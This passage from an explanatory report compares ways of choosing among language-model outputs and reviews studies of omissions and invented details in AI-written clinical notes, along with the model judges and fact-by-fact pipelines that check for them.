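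TutorRL-7B, a model trained for tutoring, wrote 32 candidate replies for each conversation. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Mistral Small 3.2 24B each wrote 64 candidate reviews per paper. All candidates were ancestral samples. A small Llama model estimated the probability of each strategy or score, and another Qwen model rated how good each candidate would be if that strategy or score were the right one. Daheim and Gurevych then compared four ways of choosing:

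- Sampling returns a candidate without any selection.
- The Bayes rule picks the candidate with the highest average rating, weighted by the probabilities of the strategies or scores.
- The Bayes rule with conformal pruning does the same but considers only the strategies or scores in a 95% prediction set.
- Minmax picks the candidate with the best worst-case rating within that set.

Separate reward models evaluated the results. For tutoring, they used 3,100 test examples.

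| Rule | Average reward | Share of replies that beat the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.858 | 71.6% |
| Bayes | 0.892 | 75.4% |
| Bayes with conformal pruning | 0.892 | 75.2% |
| Minmax | 0.809 | 62.2% |

Minmax did worse than no selection. The generic and telling strategies, which usually make for poor teaching, were in more than half of the prediction sets. They also tended to have the lowest ratings, so minmax picked the reply that best fit those strategies. The sets contained 77% of the strategies on average, because the Llama model identified the right strategy only 47.3% of the time.

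Results for reviews were better. The table shows how actionable the criticisms were, on a scale from 1 to 4, for submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR and for papers in NLPEER, a collection of peer reviews.

| Model and papers | Sampling | Bayes | Minmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, ICLR | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Mistral, ICLR | 1.92 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3, ICLR | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
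| Gemma 3, NLPEER | 1.89 | 2.15 | 1.93 |
| Mistral, NLPEER | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3, NLPEER | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

The Bayes rule improved on sampling in every row, and minmax did so in all but the last. For Qwen's ICLR reviews, minmax scored best on the other three criteria, which were whether the criticisms were verifiable, helpful and grounded in the paper. Pruning hardly changed the Bayes rule's results and cut the number of ratings needed by up to about half.

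Daheim and Gurevych also varied the number of candidates from 16 to 192 for Mistral's ICLR reviews. More candidates improved the Bayes rule's results on every criterion but made minmax's worse, a decline that resembles the beam search curse. They suspect that the prediction sets were too wide.

No human judged these texts, and neither task involves drug names or doses. Still, the tutoring result suggests that a worst-case rule in medical software could produce a leaflet too cautious to be useful if the prediction set includes many improbable dangers.

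### Other risk-sensitive methods

Risk-sensitive selection has also worked well. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among a chatbot's candidate replies using several ratings R of each one. Instead of averaging the ratings, they compute

V = −(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−βR))

A larger β gives low ratings more weight. With β at 1, a reply with ratings of 9, 9, 9 and 3 gets a V of about 4.4, although its average is 7.5. A reply with four ratings of 7 gets a V of 7, so it ranks higher. The most successful version takes all the replies with a V close to the highest and picks the one whose ratings differ least.

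Compared with picking the reply with the best average, this version raised the mean human rating from 7.56 to 8.08. For the worst tenth of prompts, the mean rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was only 0.1 points where raters mostly agreed and 1.0 where they disagreed most. The cautious rule probably improved the overall average as well because an average of a few widely differing ratings is unreliable, so the reply with the highest one often ranks first by chance. The risk here is that some people dislike a reply, which is different from the risk that it omits a dose.

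Developers can also build caution into training. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a criterion based on CVaR instead of average reward to make two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, less likely to produce toxic text. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) applies similar risk measures to training on human preferences. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) lets users adjust a single model's caution after training. Such training discourages only outputs that the reward function scores badly, so it would help preserve a drug name only if the reward function penalised losing one.

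### Who sets the costs

The threshold depends only on the relative costs of the errors, so nobody has to set an absolute cost for a wrong drug name. But someone has to decide whether a missed allergy is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false one. The threshold is 0.09 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. A patient, a doctor and a software company may well choose different ratios. The ratio may also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the amount of the payment. Likewise, missing a penicillin allergy is worse when the patient is about to receive penicillin.

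Elkan shows that even experts can write down costs that contradict each other. A well-known dataset on bank loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing a customer leaves the bank with the same amount of money whether or not they would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The mistake was to count the missed profit as a loss when the bank refuses a good customer, but not to count the profit as a gain when it lends to one. Elkan advises listing benefits instead of costs and measuring them all from the bank's position before the decision.

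### Too many warnings

A low threshold produces many false alarms. With a cost of 10 for a missed warning and 1 for a false alarm, ten out of eleven warnings right at the threshold are unnecessary. The calculation includes the nuisance of each false alarm, but not its effect on how people treat later warnings.

Hospitals have long seen this with software that warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter.

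If doctors ignore 90% of warnings regardless of content, a needed warning prevents 1 unit of harm on average instead of 10. If a false warning still does 1 unit of harm, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.5, so the system should show far fewer warnings.

However, the systematic review found that 29.4% to 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may mean that the alert was a duplicate or that the doctor already knew of an exception. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* provides some evidence of fatigue itself from British hospitals, where nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. These were self-reports from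 a single point in time, so they don't prove that the alerts were the cause.

One remedy is to reserve the strongest alerts for the most serious risks. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that uses three levels of alert.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
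| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The alert levels covered different kinds of problem, so the form of the alert doesn't fully explain the differences. Even so, a reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred offers little protection for a critical item. The study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not take, warnings for doses and frequencies, and reminders for low-risk problems.

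## Omissions in clinical notes and checks for missing content

Hospital software can warn a doctor about a penicillin allergy only if the allergy is in the patient's record. AI scribes now draft part of that record, and they have to leave out most of what is said in a consultation to condense it into a note.

An omission in a clinical note is harder to define than a wrong word, because a summary is supposed to leave some things out. A transcript should contain every word the patient says, so a program can compare it with a correct transcript and count the gaps. A clinical note, by contrast, should leave out small talk, but leaving out an allergy is dangerous, and the note reads just as smoothly either way. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, point out that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember a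 missing one. This is difficult when the doctor reviews the note after seeing several more patients.

Sometimes a false statement replaces the missing item. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The study counts this as a wrong entry, but the note also omits the allergy, and a blank field might at least have prompted someone to ask.

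Doctors also leave things out of their notes. *An intelligent listening framework for capturing encounter notes from a doctor-patient dialog* cites a 1975 comparison of 51 taped conversations in a children's clinic with the written records, which omitted 12% of the allergies mentioned.

### How often AI-written notes leave things out

Human reviewers have found that most errors in AI-written notes are omissions. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 14 simulated consultations, and omissions made up 86.3% of the errors. When Biro and colleagues tested two commercial AI scribes, omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's.

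A much larger audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), found a different mix. It put the same 142 consultations, all recorded with actors, simulated or scripted, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. A language model searched each note twelve times for errors. The same model and one from another company then reviewed the more important candidate errors, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 were upheld. At least one of these errors appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

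The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergy and medication information. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and left out the allergy status. In another, the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. The group also includes invented details. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

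Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings, far below the 54% to 86.3% in the human audits. Much of the difference comes from the review method. The reviewers upheld 24.6% of the candidate inventions but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, because they could check an invention against the transcript but had to judge what belonged in the note to confirm an omission. They also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note.

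The share of notes flagged also depends on the review method. On a sample of 115 notes, the strict review flagged 28%. When the researchers told one of the reviewing models to keep anything that a reasonable person would want corrected, it flagged 97%. A figure such as "one note in three" therefore means little unless the reader knows the review standard. Clinicians did, however, uphold 32 of the 33 verified findings they checked.

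### Why model judges miss omissions

Companies that produce thousands of notes a day can't have people audit them all, so many use a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, tested such judges.

The test required notes with exactly one known error. Clinicians' original notes were unsuitable because all 98 that the team's models audited differed from their transcripts in some important way. The models repaired these notes, then made flawed copies by removing one fact or by adding or changing one. Each judge scored the flawed copy and the intact note separately. A judge that guessed would give the flawed copy the lower score half the time, for a result of 0.5.

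Eight versions of a judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or changed content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing content. In practice a judge is given a note without an intact copy for comparison, and the results were worse under that condition. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged about 41% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

The judge can look up an invented drug in the transcript, but a missing drug leaves no phrase in the note to look up, so the judge has no obvious place to start when checking for omissions. Fox and colleagues connect this to an earlier explanation of the same weakness in language models generally, that the attention mechanism matches tokens with other tokens and a gap contains none.

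Rewording the instructions did little. A judge from the team's own commercial product was instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting this line lowered the share of omissions it caught from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling it to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but it flagged 12.1% of complete notes under all three wordings. More time to reason helped some judges, and a judge from Google's Gemini family did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with 2% false alarms. Both were still much better at finding added or changed content.

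### Checking one fact at a time

Performance recovered when the researchers replaced the open question with many small ones. In their pipeline, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. A third checks whether the note contains each fact, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The list alone accounted for only about a third of the improvement. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the list but asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786.

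The verdicts on individual facts also have to stay separate, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average, just as one wrong drug name hardly changes the word error rate. On average, the pipeline found 95.3% of the listed facts in complete notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission. At the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on the share of listed facts found caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

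A cheaper method uses one long prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them before giving a score. An automatic search for better prompts produced this prompt, which worked only when the model was allowed to reason. The table compares both methods with the best ordinary judge on the constructed notes and on 261 notes from the three commercial scribes.

| Method | Constructed notes: omissions caught | False alarms | Scribes' notes: omissions caught | False alarms |
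|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline, fact by fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Even on the constructed notes, the better method missed more than 60% of the omissions. On the scribes' notes, both methods caught more but raised far more alarms. Some of those alarms were probably correct, since many real problems had gone unmarked in the strict audit. With a stricter threshold chosen on the same notes, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A clinic would have to choose its own threshold the same way.

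Both methods missed nearly all omissions of facts that a note states twice. If a fact is missing from its main place but remains in another section, a fact-by-fact check finds it there and passes the note. The pipeline caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. Less information is lost in these cases, but a doctor who reads only the allergy list would still miss an allergy recorded elsewhere in the note.

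People also miss many omissions. In studies that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and clinicians who had the source text found 50.4%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation software and designed the pipeline themselves, though they have published the prompts and the constructed notes.

### Learning what belongs in a summary

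Both methods rely on a language model to decide which facts matter, but two models that graded the same details without written criteria agreed barely more often than chance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses past practice to judge which facts matter. For decades, doctors have written a short account of each patient's hospital stay, and what they included shows what they thought was important.

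The researchers took 5,000 admissions to one hospital, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. For each sentence, GPT-5-mini judged whether the doctor's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A much smaller network then learned to predict, from the sentence and its place in the record, whether a doctor would have included its content. For a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR works in three steps:

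1. The network ranks every sentence in the patient's notes by this predicted probability.
2. A language model checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100.
3. The system reports those that it doesn't cover, with the highest-ranked first.

Two clinicians reviewed summaries of 25 admissions without knowing which system had proposed each omission. The comparison system used a model judge, GPT-5-mini, to rate the importance of every sentence and was otherwise the same. Each system proposed ten omissions per summary.

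| | OmitEHR | Full model-judge pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary that both confirmed | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Summaries with at least one omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR also cost about a sixth as much to run. But the clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed only 28% of its proposals. Every proposal came with a short explanation from a language model, and the researchers included no false proposals to test whether the clinicians would reject them.

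The study measured how many proposals were right, but not how many omissions the system missed. A typical admission has about 200 sentences whose content doctors put in their own summaries, which is partly why the system's top 100 sentences included only about 52% of them. A system that learns from doctors' habits will also learn to omit what they omit. For example, if doctors usually record allergies in another part of the discharge papers, the system may rank an allergy too low for anyone to check.

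### High blood pressure reported as normal

When the source consists of measurements, ordinary code can identify what matters. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used data from devices in the homes of people with dementia. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 177 mmHg, above the study's limit of 140, but the AI-written summary read "Blood pressure remained within normal limits."

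The researchers' program compares each reading with a fixed range, lists the abnormal ones, and searches the summary for the measurement's name and a phrase such as "abnormally high". When four small language models received the raw readings, their summaries mentioned at most 2.1% of the abnormal events. One model's summaries mentioned none, yet another model rated them 4 out of 5 for clarity. When the input included averages, extremes and warning flags, the same four models' summaries mentioned 18.8% to 36.7% of the events. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, based on graphs of the readings, mentioned 45.7%.

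These differences probably exaggerate the benefit of graphs. Gemini is a much larger model, and its instructions prescribed the exact phrases the program searches for. The instructions for the raw readings gave neither the phrases nor the normal ranges.

Searching for a phrase isn't enough to verify the details. In another case, the summary mentioned high blood pressure but gave the peak as 150 shortly after 1 p.m. The true peak was 188 at 2:36 p.m. A check also has to compare the value and the time.

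### The general form of a check

These systems share a basic design that would also work for translations and transcripts:

1. Extract the critical items from the source without looking at the output. Keep each item's value, whether it is affirmed or negated, and the passage it came from.
2. Look for each item in the output and record a separate verdict, which can be present, absent or different.
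3. Send every critical item that is absent or different to a person, together with the passage from the source.

With the passage, the doctor doesn't have to remember the consultation. Someone who reads "patient says penicillin gave her a rash" next to an empty allergy field can recognise the omission at once.

A complete system needs checks in both directions, because a check from source to output doesn't look for invented content. The name check for prescriptions described earlier runs from output to source, so it removes invented medicines but can't detect a missing one.

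Comparing the note with the transcript can't reveal content that the transcript lacks. If the speech recogniser has turned "Rapamune" into "Verapamil", the transcript and the note agree and the check passes. The check also misses an answer that the microphone didn't pick up, or a medicine that the patient identified only by holding up the box.

The extraction step can also fail. Fox and colleagues' extractor recovered 646 of 650 facts from scripted consultations. On recordings of spoken consultations, however, an early version produced lists with serious faults a third of the time. It had trouble with garbled speech and filler.

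Checks for missing content can also fail when a doctor changes their mind. In one consultation from the scribe audit, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately chose a brace instead. Two scribes recorded the splint as applied. A check that extracted "thumb splint" from the transcript would find it in the note and report no problem.

Checking more items catches more omissions but causes more false alarms, which lead doctors to ignore warnings. When the pipeline also flagged missing facts of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

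### Whether the decoding rule causes these omissions

Decoding could plausibly drop an allergy from a note. If 45% of a model's possible summaries mention the allergy, a rule that favours the majority version will leave it out, as in the earlier example of 20 sampled summaries. But none of the clinical studies cited here changed the decoding rule while keeping the model and instructions fixed, so the link between decoding and omissions is unproved.

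The nearest evidence comes from Kernberg and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT-4 for three notes on each consultation. On average, 53% of the expected items were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. The model could evidently produce many of the items it left out of a given note, which suggests that combining several notes could recover some of them. However, the researchers requested all three notes in the same conversation, so the later ones may have depended on the earlier ones. The remaining items, about 17%, were never correct, but three attempts are too few to show that these were model errors. Even if the notes were independent, an item with a 0.3 probability of appearing in each note would be missing from all three 34% of the time.

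Tomov and colleagues compared decoding rules on news summaries, but they counted missing and invented facts together and did not look at critical items separately.

Some omissions are at least as likely to have other causes. In 53 of the scribe audit's findings, the note lacked a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. All 53 came from one product, with both of its note templates, which suggests a fault in how that product structures its notes. Kernberg and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to fall as transcripts got longer.

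The sampling test described earlier could show whether the decoding rule caused the omissions. Outside researchers would find it difficult to run, since Fox and colleagues could not even find out which versions of the three commercial scribes they were testing.
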